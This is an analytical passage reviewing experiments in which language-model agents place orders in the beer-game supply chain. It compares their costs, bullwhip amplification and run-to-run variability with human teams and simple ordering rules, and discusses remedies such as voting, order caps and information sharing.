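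The buyer might also want to keep training its copy after installing it. The firm's own orders and costs would be the easiest data to use, but training on them would be closer to the separate training that did worse than no training.

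## Chains run by language models: average cost and order swings

Most firms that want an automated buyer will describe the job in plain English to a general-purpose language model and let it place orders, rather than train their own. Two groups of researchers have tested whole chains of such buyers. Long and colleagues found costs as much as 80% below those of student teams, though that figure depends on a human average that a few very bad teams pushed up. Jiang and colleagues found that model-run chains amplify order swings and neglect goods on order, much as human teams do. The two findings are compatible because cost and amplification are separate measures.

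### Four copies of one model

Long and colleagues gave the four roles in each chain to separate copies of the same model. The retailer's prompt gives the usual costs and the delays. An order takes one week to reach the wholesaler, and the beer arrives two weeks after the wholesaler ships it. The prompt then lists the current stock, the backlog, the latest incoming order, the last order placed and the last delivery received.

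Pipeline inventory is missing from that list. It seems to have been optional, so an agent that didn't receive it would have had to work out how much beer was on the way.

*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier *Harvard Business Review* article by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, reported that Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 failed to give an order in the required format in more than a quarter of cases. DeepSeek-R1 ran the chain with the lowest cost in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, so format failures are a poor guide to how well a model can order.

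The human results come from Georgia Tech students who played under the same conditions. In the table's "best set-up", every agent was told what customers were buying and had a spending limit.

| Chain of four | Average cost over 20 weeks | Share of human mean ($3,207) | Share of human median ($1,735) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model | $728 | 23% | 42% |
| Small Qwen model, best set-up | $652 | 20% | 38% |
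| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | 65% | 120% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, best set-up | $1,063 | 33% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 67% | 123% |
| GPT-5 mini, best set-up | $1,596 | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 221% | 409% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 366% | 677% |

The choice of model mattered far more than any other factor. The largest saving in the earlier article was 67%, from Llama 4 Maverick. The newer figure of 80% comes from the small Qwen model.

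It isn't certain which Qwen model that was. The paper's main text calls it Qwen-3 4B, but the appendix table lists the same results under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Long and colleagues credit the best results to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and they count Qwen-3 4B among them. Qwen2.5 3B Instruct is an older kind of model that lacks this ability, so if the table is right, the lowest-cost chain in the study ran without the feature they credit for the best results.

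The wording of the task also affected costs. In one test, the researchers changed the goal from minimizing total costs to minimizing "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". This cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini. Their table shows that it raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for the small Qwen model, although they call the effect on advanced models negligible. A firm could therefore lose much of the saving it expected from a model by changing one sentence of its instructions.

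### Which human teams?

The human mean of $3,207 is an average over eleven teams. Five teams spent between $696 and $1,091, two spent about $1,700 and $2,000, and four spent between $4,700 and $8,800. The last four account for 76% of the total.

The median student team's cost was $1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's average without help. Seven of the 11 teams beat that average. Only one team beat the small Qwen model's average of $728, but the model's saving is 58% against the student median, compared with 77% against the student mean.

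Long and colleagues had already dropped a twelfth team, which spent $208,920. Including it would raise the human mean above $20,000 but the median only to $1,880. The human mean is therefore a poor basis for a percentage, because it depends so much on whether that one team is counted.

Comparing a model's mean cost with a human median is slightly unfair to the model, because the mean includes some very expensive runs and a typical run probably costs less. Comparing medians would be fairest, but the study doesn't report them for the models.

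The 25-week results look similar, though only six human teams remain after another exclusion. Their median cost was $3,528, against averages of $3,927 for GPT-5 mini and $4,026 for Llama 4 Maverick. The small Qwen model averaged $1,585, almost exactly what the best human team spent. (The paper gives a human mean of $6,739 for this version, but the six results it lists average $6,239.)

A second benchmark, which needs no human players, is the timid chain described earlier, in which every tier repeats the orders it receives. It would cost $408 over 20 weeks with the standard game's delays, and less than $200 with the shorter delays in the prompt. Every chain in the table and every student team cost more than that. The rule's cost is low because of a convenient starting stock, which under the shorter delays is just enough to cover the jump in demand. A real buyer couldn't count on that. Still,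 the comparison shows how much of the cost in this game comes from the players' own reactions.

### Swings when demand is steady

Jiang and colleagues used Croson and Donohue's game, in which demand varies randomly between 0 and 8 cases a week. This gives a buyer no good reason to vary its orders more than the demand it faces. They ran each kind of chain 32 times for 20 weeks, using two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

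They treat the demand pattern as known to the agents, although the prompts they publish don't state it. An agent that had to infer the pattern would have had some reason to treat a week of high demand as new information.

The table shows chains in which all four agents ran on the same model and saw only their own tier. The student figures come from the large replication described earlier.

| Chain | Total cost | Median variance of orders | Mean variance of orders | Reported rise in variance |
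|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $751 | 18.7 | 39.4 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $487 | 12.3 | 29.4 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | $642 | 23.1 | 58.5 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | $567 | 13.9 | 31.4 | 74% |
| Students, Texas | – | 20.5 | 8,434 | – |
| Students, Wisconsin | – | 30.9 | 1,148 | – |

Variance rose from tier to tier far more often than chance would explain (p < 0.001). The size of the rise is less clear because Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether the percentages apply to one link or to the whole chain. If they apply to each of the three links between tiers, the factory's orders varied five to six times as much as the retailer's, about what Croson and Donohue found among students. If they apply to the whole chain, the ratio was only about 1.8, and the models did better than the professionals in that study, whose ratio was 2.3.

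The models' mean order variance was a tiny fraction of the students', because some students panicked and ordered tens of thousands of cases, while no model placed orders that large. By median variance, the models were only somewhat steadier than the students, and GPT-4.1's median was higher than that of the Texas students. Even the steadiest model-run chain had a median nearly twice the variance of customer demand.

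To test whether the agents accounted for goods already on order, the researchers followed Croson and Donohue in comparing how strongly orders responded to those goods and to stock. In every chain, agents responded less to goods on order than to stock (p < 0.001), even when they could see the stock at all four tiers. The sizes of the two responses were not published, so it is unclear whether the models neglected goods on order as much as the students did, who almost ignored them.

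Long and colleagues also conclude that untrained models neglect the pipeline and overreact to backlogs. In an earlier article that sounded more optimistic, they wrote that newer models often used an order-up-to rule, which counts the pipeline in full. The two accounts may be compatible, because a model can choose the right rule but undercount what is on order when applying it. Even a perfect count wouldn't prevent amplification if the model kept changing its target.

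### How a cheap chain can still amplify

Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 at all four tiers cut the chain's cost by 35% and the median variance of its orders by 34%, but the rise in variance fell only from 82% to 80%. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 cut the cost by 12% and the median variance by 40%, while the rise in variance stayed at 74%.

The stronger models made order swings smaller at every tier, but the swings still grew by about the same proportion on the way to the factory. A variance ratio between tiers doesn't show the improvement, because halving the swings at every tier leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is useful for estimating what would happen in a longer chain, but a factory manager would care more about the size of the swings.

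Cost is also a poor measure of order swings, because neither game charges for changing an order. Suppose a shop that sells 4 cases every week switches from ordering 4 each week to ordering 8 one week and none the next. The variance of its orders rises from 0 to 16, and its supplier has to ship in the same uneven pattern, but the shop holds only 2 extra cases on average, which adds $1 a week to its costs.

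The two studies also used different demand. In Long and colleagues' game, customers permanently double their orders, so even a well-run chain would show some amplification as it rebuilt its stock. A well-run chain would show none in the steady game. The same buyer could therefore keep costs low in the first game and amplify orders in the second.

Average cost also depends on the length of the game. The six student teams had spent an average of $2,903 by week 20 and $6,239 by week 25, so more than half of their cost came in the last five weeks. In separate sets of runs with language models, the average cost of the 25-week game was 83% higher than that of the 20-week game with GPT-5 mini, and more than twice as high with the small Qwen model.

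Late costs are to be expected when a chain over-orders during a shortage and then pays to hold the excess stock. In Sterman's experiment, stocks peaked between weeks 25 and 30. A 20-week game ends before most of those costs arise, so it understates the cost of over-ordering by any buyer, human or software.

Long and colleagues wrote in an early article that the newest systems "overcame the bullwhip effect". Neither that article nor the later paper gives a variance ratio to support this. The claims in the later paper are more careful, and its charts show orders spreading out more widely at each tier towards the factory. So the two research groups now disagree less about amplification than their headlines suggest.

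### One strong buyer among weaker ones

Real firms choose their software separately, so a strong model at one tier may operate alongside weaker ones at the others. Jiang and colleagues tested this situation by placing one reasoning model in a chain with three ordinary ones, at each position in turn.

The stronger model helped a little at the retailer. At the wholesaler, distributor or factory, it lowered its own tier's cost but raised the whole chain's cost above that of a chain with four weaker models. The variance of orders also rose. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the pattern with the DeepSeek models in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, a short version of the same work. The researchers show the cost increase in charts and report no significance test for it, so its size and reliability are uncertain.

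A capable wholesaler could cut its own costs while raising the chain's total. Suppose it trims its average stock by 10 cases and saves $5 a week. The retailer now waits longer for its beer and carries an average of 6 more cases in backlog, which costs $6 a week. The chain loses $1 a week, but anyone who checks only the wholesaler's accounts will see an improvement. If the retailer also reacts to the late deliveries by ordering extra, the loss grows.

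Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to short-sighted and self-interested behaviour. "Self-interested" seems too strong, because they charged each agent for its own tier and told it to minimize cost and to decide "solely based on your own current state and local information". An agent that lowers its own cost is following those instructions. The experiment shows that such instructions can hurt the chain, which matters for any firm that plans to write similar ones, but it doesn't show that the models prefer their own interests when given a choice.

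The retailer's position may be special because errors made near the customer pass through the most tiers, as in the mathematical models. A capable model acting as distributor receives orders that two weaker models have already distorted.

How well a model manages a single firm's stock also only weakly predicts how it behaves in a chain. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several inventory problems, including one in which a single firm placed repeated orders with random demand and random delivery times, and the beer game.

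| Model | Average cost, single firm | Average cost, beer game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 332 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 542 | 30.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 649 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 794 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1,090 | 15.1 |

The two models with the highest costs in the single firm had the lowest costs in the beer game. A firm that chose its buying model by single-firm cost would therefore have chosen badly for the beer game, though five models are too few to establish a general rule.

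Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller places one order for a single day and throws away whatever doesn't sell. People tend to order too close to average demand in that problem, and Gemini was the only model without this bias. In the beer game, however, it had the highest cost and the largest amplification, though all five models amplified demand. Zhao and colleagues measure amplification by dividing one tier's standard deviation by that of the tier below. They report values of 19 and 29 for Gemini, equivalent to variance ratios of roughly 370 and 820.

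In their service figures for the beer game, the column for the share of periods with a stockout seems to be swapped with the column for stock relative to demand. The stockout column contains values above 1, which is impossible for a share. If the columns are swapped, GPT-4o never ran out of beer and held almost three weeks' worth of stock.

### Against simple ordering rules

Beating students is a low bar for software that has to compete with a formula, which a firm can run for almost nothing.

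In their steady game, Jiang and colleagues ran the recent-sales formula mentioned earlier. It averages recent sales, multiplies by the lead time, and adds any backlog to get a target, then orders the difference between that target and what the firm has or expects. The formula showed no significant amplification (p = 0.37) and no sign of neglecting the pipeline (p = 0.99). Because it counts the pipeline by construction, the second result shows that the test that found neglect in the language models doesn't find it in every buyer.

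The first result is more surprising, because the theory covered earlier predicts that a target based on recent demand will amplify swings. This rule could have dampened them because it follows sales, which can't exceed a firm's stock, and limits each order to a fixed capacity. If the language models faced no such limit, it gave the rule an advantage in the comparison. The p-value of 0.37 also means only that the test found no clear effect. The study doesn't give the rule's cost, so the rule might have kept orders steady while customers waited, as the timid chain did.

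*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does report costs for the same rule, as well as for a base-stock policy and three DeepSeek-R1 buyers. One of the three buyers was a smaller version that could look up passages from supply-chain textbooks and training material. Each chain ran for 12 weeks.

| Weekly customer demand | Base-stock | Recent-sales rule | DeepSeek-R1, full size | DeepSeek-R1, smaller | Smaller, with textbooks |
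|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | $296 | $360 | $187 | $215 | $193 |
| Random, 0 to 4 | $523 | $412 | $340 | $393 | $351 |
| Random, 0 to 8 | $392 | $265 | $226 | $373 | $365 |
| Seasonal | $274 | $422 | $439 | $503 | $421 |
| Bell curve around 4 | $322 | $232 | $172 | $207 | $188 |

The full-size model beat both rules in four of five cases. In the seasonal case, where demand switched between a low and a high range every three weeks, the base-stock policy performed best by a wide margin.

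But the base-stock policy was a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues set its target equal to each tier's production capacity, which was 20 cases in most of the tests, instead of looking for a good value. When customers want 4 cases a week and goods take two weeks to arrive, a target of 20 leaves about 12 unneeded cases at every tier. Holding them costs $24 a week across the chain, or $288 over 12 weeks, nearly all of the policy's $296 cost. A target of 8 would have avoided this expense once the starting stock was gone.

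The textbooks lowered the smaller model's costs in all five cases. They also raised its scores on two professional supply-chain exams to 78% and 82%, above the pass mark in both. But passing the exams evidently did not ensure good weekly ordering. When demand varied between 0 and 8, the model's costs with the textbooks were still 38% higher than those of the recent-sales rule.

A rough calculation gives a fairer benchmark for the steady game of Jiang and colleagues. It assumes that 4 cases a week were already moving through the chain at the start, as in the standard game, and that all four tiers repeated each order they received. Each tier would then keep about 12 cases in stock on average, and the chain would cost about $480 over 20 weeks, with no amplification of orders. The DeepSeek-R1 chain cost $487, and the other three cost between $567 and $751. On these assumptions, the best language-model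 chain only matched buyers that repeat every order, and a well-chosen fixed target would have done better than either.

None of these experiments compares a language model with a properly tuned base-stock policy in the same game. That comparison would be cheap to run, and a firm would want to see the result before replacing a working ordering formula with a language model.

### Errors in the human direction, but not of human size

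Researchers often describe the models' mistakes as humanlike. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) examined this claim in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, using 11 models and nine published experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the direction of a human effect but were much worse at reproducing the range of human answers. They did better in tasks for one person than in tasks where several people react to one another.

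One of their tasks is directly relevant to ordering. People forecast the next value from a series of past demand. When the underlying level of demand is stable, the best forecast gives the latest figure a weight of 0. People gave it 0.59, GPT-4 gave it 0.16, and Qwen 2.5 72B gave it 0.40.

These weights act as the smoothing weight *b* in the earlier amplification formula. For an order-up-to buyer with a two-week lead time, a weight of 0.16 multiplies the variance of orders by about 2.2 at each tier, a weight of 0.40 by about 5.2, and the human weight of 0.59 by about 9. Nobody has shown that the models forecast the same way inside the beer game. If they do, overreaction of this size would explain why model-run chains in the experiments amplified demand but mostly swung less than human ones.

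Models' orders also vary less than people's. A chain of models produces few of the absurd orders that worsen human averages, so a firm can't use it to estimate how often its human buyers would cause a disaster. Models may still place absurd orders, depending largely on their instructions.

Wang and colleagues ran a 24-week game with the same customer demand as Jiang and colleagues, and told agents to be cautious, neutral or willing to take risks. With neutral agents, the variance of the factory's orders was 109 times that of customer demand. The ratio was 246 with risk-takers and 54,216 with cautious agents. The ratio for cautious agents implies that the factory's weekly orders had a standard deviation of roughly 600 cases, while customers bought an average of 4 cases a week.

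Caution did the most damage because each tier added its own safety margin to an order that already contained the margins of the tiers below. "Avoid stockouts" is a natural instruction for a manager to give a buyer, and it works well enough for one firm with a patient supplier. The neutral chain's orders also swung considerably, although Wang and colleagues describe them as relatively stable. Its factory figure of 109 is far above anything Jiang and colleagues report for a very similar game, though a few extreme orders could account for much of that gap.

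GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the newest models in these experiments, date from the summer of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the cost and order swings of a chain run by the best models of late 2026. Comparisons within each model family suggest that both would fall. They give less reason to expect amplification to disappear, because the move to reasoning models left it almost unchanged.

*EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for language-model agents, includes a 25-week beer game in which demand jumps from 100 units to 400 in the second week, a harsher shock than usual. The model runs only one of the four tiers, and fixed formulas run the rest. This design can rank models as individual buyers, but a model's mistakes have little chance to compound because the other tiers follow formulas.

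## Differences between repeated runs of the same language-model chain

Most of the costs in the last section are averages over repeated runs, but a firm that hands its buying to a chain of agents gets only one run. Suppose one chain costs $1,500 every time, and another costs $1,000 in nine runs out of ten and $6,000 in the tenth. Both average $1,500, but the second will eventually fill a warehouse or leave customers waiting for weeks.

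Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times with each of three models, keeping the demand, the prompt and the rules the same.

| Model | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst run | Worst run ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 | 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 | 2.2 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so GPT-5 mini's costs had a standard deviation of about $1,770.

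If one run in 30 goes that badly, a shop that bought 3,000 products through separate chains could expect about 100 of them to fail this way every 25 weeks. Thirty runs are also too few to reliably reveal rarer failures. If one run in 100 failed disastrously, a test of 30 runs would have a 74% chance of showing no such failure.

A chain can give similar results from run to run and still perform poorly. In the 20-week game, GPT-4o mini's coefficient of variation was only 13%, compared with 42% for GPT-5 mini, but GPT-4o mini's average cost was more than three times as high.

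Costs varied even more among human teams, with a coefficient of variation of about 90% across the 11 student teams in the 20-week game. That figure includes differences in skill between teams, whereas the model's results vary even when the team stays the same. Still, a firm that replaced a varied group of human buyers with copies of one model might see less variation, though more than a fixed formula would produce.

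All three models date from 2025, and later ones still give inconsistent results on other tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks were run repeatedly, the share of tasks with varying scores ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. The second model's share was only 25% on the full set of 87 tasks. Its scores barely changed on most tasks but varied widely on a few, so an average over all the tasks would hide the variation.

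### What agent bullwhip measures

Two runs can have the same total cost even though the agents placed quite different orders. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome from consistency of the path an agent takes, and the coefficient of variation of total cost measures only the first. To study the path, Long and colleagues calculate the variance in orders across runs for each tier and week. Agent bullwhip is the growth of this variance from one tier to the next in the same week, or from one week to the next at the same tier.

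The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns variance in orders across the weeks of a single run. The invented orders below show how this can differ from the variance between repeated runs. Each cell gives a tier's orders in weeks 5, 10 and 15.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A, retailer | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Chain A, factory | 2, 8, 14 | 2, 8, 14 | 2, 8, 14 |
| Chain B, retailer | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 9, 10 | 8, 7, 6 |
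| Chain B, factory | 8, 8, 8 | 10, 12, 16 | 6, 4, 0 |

In Chain A, the factory's orders swing much more than the retailer's, which is a strong ordinary bullwhip effect. Every run is identical, so the chain has no agent bullwhip, and a manager could learn its pattern and plan around it.

In chain B, the factory's orders in the three runs are 8, 10 and 6 in week 5, with a variance of 2.7. By week 15 they are 8, 16 and 0, and the variance is 42.7. The retailer's variance in week 15 is only 2.7, so the runs differ more at the factory than at the retailer. Someone who tested this chain only once and got run 1 would see constant orders. Averaging the three runs would also hide the differences, because the factory's average order is 8 in all three weeks.

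In 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B and the usual jump in demand, Long and colleagues found that orders differed more between runs at tiers further from the customer, and that the differences at a given tier grew as the game went on. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and those of the distributor and factory differed most.

They show this in charts and don't report the ratios, so it is hard to say how fast the spread grew. Some widening is also inevitable, because every run starts from the same position and has little chance to diverge in the first weeks. With fairly smooth forecasts, the widening in the linear model described earlier is nearly over after about five weeks. Week-by-week variances from the real runs would show whether it lasts longer in them.

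### Orders diverge even when demand never changes

Demand was identical in all 30 runs, so it can't by itself explain why the runs differed. But the jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases might have triggered the differences, if the agents over-ordered by varying amounts when their stock ran down.

Long and colleagues ran the chain repeatedly with customers ordering 4 cases every week. The agents' orders still differed between runs, modestly at the retailer and more at the upstream tiers and in later weeks. The agents' own inconsistency is therefore enough to make runs diverge without a demand shock, as the theorem on decision noise predicts.

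This means a period of steady sales does not protect a firm. It also makes constant demand a useful first test of any chain of agents, since each agent only has to keep ordering 4 cases, as in the earlier experiment with people.

### Why voting didn't help

A common way to make a language model's output more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and combine the answers. Long and colleagues did this for every order, taking the most common value or the median of 10 samples and then of 100. The runs still differed about as much as before, and extreme orders remained.

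They conclude that the trouble comes from the model's ordering policy, not from random variation between its answers. They argue that untrained models have no stable way of managing stock, so drawing more samples only repeats the same poor reasoning.

The result does rule out one simple explanation, that each answer is the right order plus a small independent error that follows a bell curve. If that were true, the median of 100 answers would have an error about one-eighth as large as a single answer's. In the linear model, the spread at every tier would shrink in the same proportion, and a change of that size would be obvious in the charts.

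But a poor policy can't make runs differ by itself. The shop in the earlier example that ignored its pipeline would go through exactly the same swings in every run. When demand, the starting position and the simulator are fixed, only randomness in producing the model's answers can make runs differ. The policy then determines how far the differences grow. Elsewhere in the paper, Long and colleagues similarly write that any noise left after voting still enters the chain and spreads upstream.

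Voting across repeated samples could fail even if sampling were the only source of randomness, because the model's answers may be split between two orders. If half are for 8 cases and half are for 20, each order is equally likely to win, however many samples the researchers draw. With a 55–45 split, the less common order still wins about 15% of votes that use 100 samples.

Differences between runs may also grow so quickly that reducing them at the start helps little. If they doubled every two weeks, making them eight times smaller at the start would delay the divergence by only six weeks. Measuring the variance between runs week by week could reveal this delay.

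Retraining halved the coefficient of variation, which Long and colleagues take as further evidence that the policy causes the spread. But their training method makes successful orders more likely, so it may also have made the model's answers less random. The experiments show that voting is a poor remedy for this chain, but not how much of the spread comes from randomness in the model's answers and how much from a policy that magnifies small differences.

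### Settings that need testing

The most obvious setting to vary is the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. A temperature of 0 should remove the randomness, because the model then always picks the most likely word. Long and colleagues don't state what temperature they used.

The same prompt can produce a different answer when the server is busier. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and that the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such numerical differences matter most when the model gives a word a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when the word is nearly certain. So they would most affect a buyer that was already about equally likely to place either of two orders.

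Engineers can remove this source of variation too. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, though its method cut server throughput by about 61.5%. A fully repeatable beer game with Qwen-3 4B, a smaller model from the same family, therefore looks feasible.

Nobody has reported that test for the beer game, but researchers have run a similar one on agents that operate a computer. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 0, removed the effect of batch size, and estimated the share of tasks that each agent would complete in three out of three attempts. That share rose from 13% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 21% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for a third. None became fully reliable, since the screens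 and programs they worked with could still vary.

A real firm never faces exactly the same week twice, but a beer game simulator repeats the same conditions in every run, so identical answers from the agents would make all 30 runs identical. Agent bullwhip would then be zero by definition, but the chain might be no safer, because the test would only be repeating one of many possible runs, perhaps an expensive one. A better test would remove the randomness and then make a trivial change, such as adding one case to the starting stock or rewording a sentence in the prompt. If the orders still differed widely between runs, the policy would be unstable in the sense that Long and colleagues intend.

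The prompt is also worth testing because its standard fields don't carry over the target or reasoning behind an agent's last order. An agent that aimed for 20 cases last week may aim for 30 this week with no record of the earlier target. This closely resembles the random error in the target in the mathematical model. Asking the agent to write down its target and justify any change might reduce the error.

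Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether this would work. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had agents reuse one written plan in every run, which brought little or no improvement over ordinary sampling. Clearer instructions helped more, raising the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts from 45% to 58%.

Memory can also make ordering worse. In the beer game of *EnterpriseBench*, a method that stores lessons from past failures doubled the retailer's cost with DeepSeek-V3 but lowered it by 14% with GPT-4.1, compared with plain step-by-step prompting. Another memory method lowered costs with both models. The benchmark gives a single cost for each method and no spread between runs, so it can't show whether memory makes an agent more consistent.

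A formula could take over the arithmetic. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested this on 1,320 problems in which a single firm manages its stock. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average scores were as follows, where higher is better:

| Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Model estimates demand, formula sets the order | 0.501 |
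| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 |

The models were good at noticing lost deliveries and real shifts in demand. But they sometimes had trouble keeping track of orders in the pipeline, and sometimes mistook random variation for a lasting change. Either error could make runs of the same chain differ if a model made it in some runs but not others.

The arrangement with the best average may not be the most consistent. A model that can override the formula can still place an extreme order. If the model only estimates demand, the formula still counts the whole pipeline, though an erratic estimate would still move the target. We don't yet know how either arrangement affects the spread between runs of a chain, because Baek and colleagues studied single firms.

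A firm could also have the model write an ordering program once and then use that program every week. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) tests this approach on inventory and other operations problems. Randomness would then enter only when the model wrote the program. The firm could test the program before using it, but would lose the model's ability to respond to news the program wasn't written to handle.

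### Order caps

A cap on an agent's total orders limits the damage it can do without changing how it reasons. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget equal to twice total customer demand. Customers order 184 cases over the 25-week game, so each agent could order at most 368 in total.

With Qwen-3 4B, the budget cap cut the mean cost by 22%, to about $1,240, and the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%. The cost of the worst run fell by 45%, to about $1,570. Retraining reduced the spread about as much and lowered the mean further, but the cap takes only a line or two of code.

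The 20-week game shows the effect of a budget on other models.

| Model | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 → $1,608 | $906 → $631 | 42% → 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 → $1,235 | $956 → $454 | 46% → 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 → $4,351 | $891 → $243 | 13% → 6% |

The coefficient of variation understates the benefit of the budget cap. GPT-5 mini's standard deviation fell by 30%, but its mean also fell by 25%, so the ratio between them hardly changed. GPT-4o mini's very low coefficient doesn't show that it ordered well, because a chain that used up its budget in every run would give similar results each time even if it ordered badly. GPT-4o mini's chain still cost well over twice as much as GPT-5 mini's with a budget.

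The main weakness is that Long and colleagues set the cap knowing what customers would order. A real firm would have to base the cap on a forecast, and forecasts tend to be wrong when a buyer most needs to order more.

Suppose the firm expects 184 cases and sets the same cap of 368, but demand jumps to 20 cases a week instead of 8. A retailer that orders only what its customers ask for will have used 356 cases of its budget by the end of week 21. It can order 12 more in week 22 and nothing in weeks 23 to 25, leaving it 68 cases short of what customers asked for. The stockout would come sooner if the retailer also tried to rebuild its stock or if the cap were tighter.

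A budget for the whole game also doesn't prevent a single huge order. An agent could overreact and order 200 cases in week 10, leave its supplier with a backlog, and then lack the money to buy what it needs later.

A limit on each week's order would prevent that, and it has some support in inventory theory. Baek and colleagues used a capped base-stock policy, which orders enough to reach a target but never more than a fixed amount at a time. In the surge above, a weekly cap of 16 cases would leave the retailer 4 cases short every week from week 5 onwards. The total shortfall would reach 84 cases by week 25, more than under the fixed budget, but managers would see the problem immediately instead of in week 22.

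In their earlier article, Long and colleagues mention another rule, which blocks new orders once inventory passes a threshold, but they tested only the budget. If the threshold applied to the inventory position, which includes goods on order, panic orders would soon trigger the block. Heavy sales during a real surge would lower the position and leave the agent room to order more. The firm would still have to set the threshold high enough to cover demand during the lead time, but it wouldn't have to predict total sales for the whole period.

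## Whether sharing information steadies the chain

An order cap limits how far an agent can overreact but doesn't remove one of the reasons it overreacts. The factory in the beer game sees only the distributor's orders, so it can't tell whether a large order means more customers or a distributor rebuilding its stock. The usual remedy is to show every tier what customers are buying, or how much stock the other tiers hold. In theory, this reduces order swings but doesn't eliminate them. Experiments with people have found modest benefits, while experiments with language models have had conflicting results.

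### What theory predicts

In the earlier example of a moving target, each tier aimed to hold stock equal to three times the latest weekly order it had received. When customer demand rose from 4 cases a week to 8, the four tiers ordered 20, 68, 260 and 1,028 cases.

Suppose instead that every tier sees customer demand and aims to hold three weeks' worth of that demand. All four targets rise from 12 cases to 24. The retailer orders 20 cases, as before. The wholesaler orders 32, which covers those 20 plus 12 for its own stock. The distributor orders 44 and the factory brews 56. A week later everyone orders 8, so the long bust disappears as well.

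Sharing information keeps each tier from mistaking its customer's restocking for demand and multiplying it. Each tier then only adds its own restocking to the order it received.

The same thing happens with a steadier forecast. Suppose each tier's target is three times the average of the last five weeks, and customer demand varies independently from week to week. If customers buy 5 extra cases in one week, the average rises by 1 and the retailer's target by 3, so the retailer orders 8 extra. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, and the retailer orders 3 fewer than usual. The variance of its orders is therefore (8² + 3²) ÷ 5², or 2.92 times that of customer demand. Continuing the calculation up the chain gives these multiples of the variance of customer demand:

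| Orders placed by | Each tier averages the orders it receives | Every tier averages customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Wholesaler | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Distributor | 41 | 11.1 |
| Factory | 172 | 17.3 |

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) analysed buyers of this kind in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. Their lower bounds for the factory come to about 73 without sharing and 17 with it. The first bound is well below the table's figure because it multiplies 2.92 by itself once per tier, which ignores how much more jagged the orders become on the way up. Judging by the bounds alone would therefore understate the benefit of sharing. (Like the earlier formulas, these figures assume that buyers can place negative orders, so real swings would be smaller.)

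Even when the tiers share information, the factory's requests vary 17 times as much as customer demand, because every tier still changes its target whenever the forecast changes. A fixed target would prevent this amplification without sharing.

Sharing customer demand should also reduce the order swings caused by language models' inconsistency. Long and colleagues write that measures such as information sharing mainly reduce swings that come from demand and don't eliminate those that come from the agents. In their linear model, though, sharing would also substantially reduce the agents' swings, because a wholesaler that forecasts from customer demand passes on the retailer's random errors without enlarging them. With the settings used earlier (*a* = 3 and *b* = 0.2), the variance at the factory caused by decision noise would fall from about 65s² to 8s². This assumes that the agents base their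 forecasts on customer demand alone, which a language model may not do even when its prompt includes that number.

### Can a supplier work it out from past orders?

*The Value of Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain* (Lee, So and Tang, 2000) studies a supplier and a retailer. Croson and Donohue list it among several theoretical studies that find sharing information saves the supplier more than the retailer. Raghunathan (2001) replied that a supplier can infer much of the same information from the retailer's past orders, so sharing may be worth less than it seems.

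In the first example, the retailer's rule amounts to ordering four times this week's demand minus three times last week's. If the supplier knows this rule and knows that customers bought 4 cases last week, it can work out from an order for 20 cases that customers bought (20 + 3 × 4) ÷ 4 = 8 cases this week, without the retailer reporting that figure.

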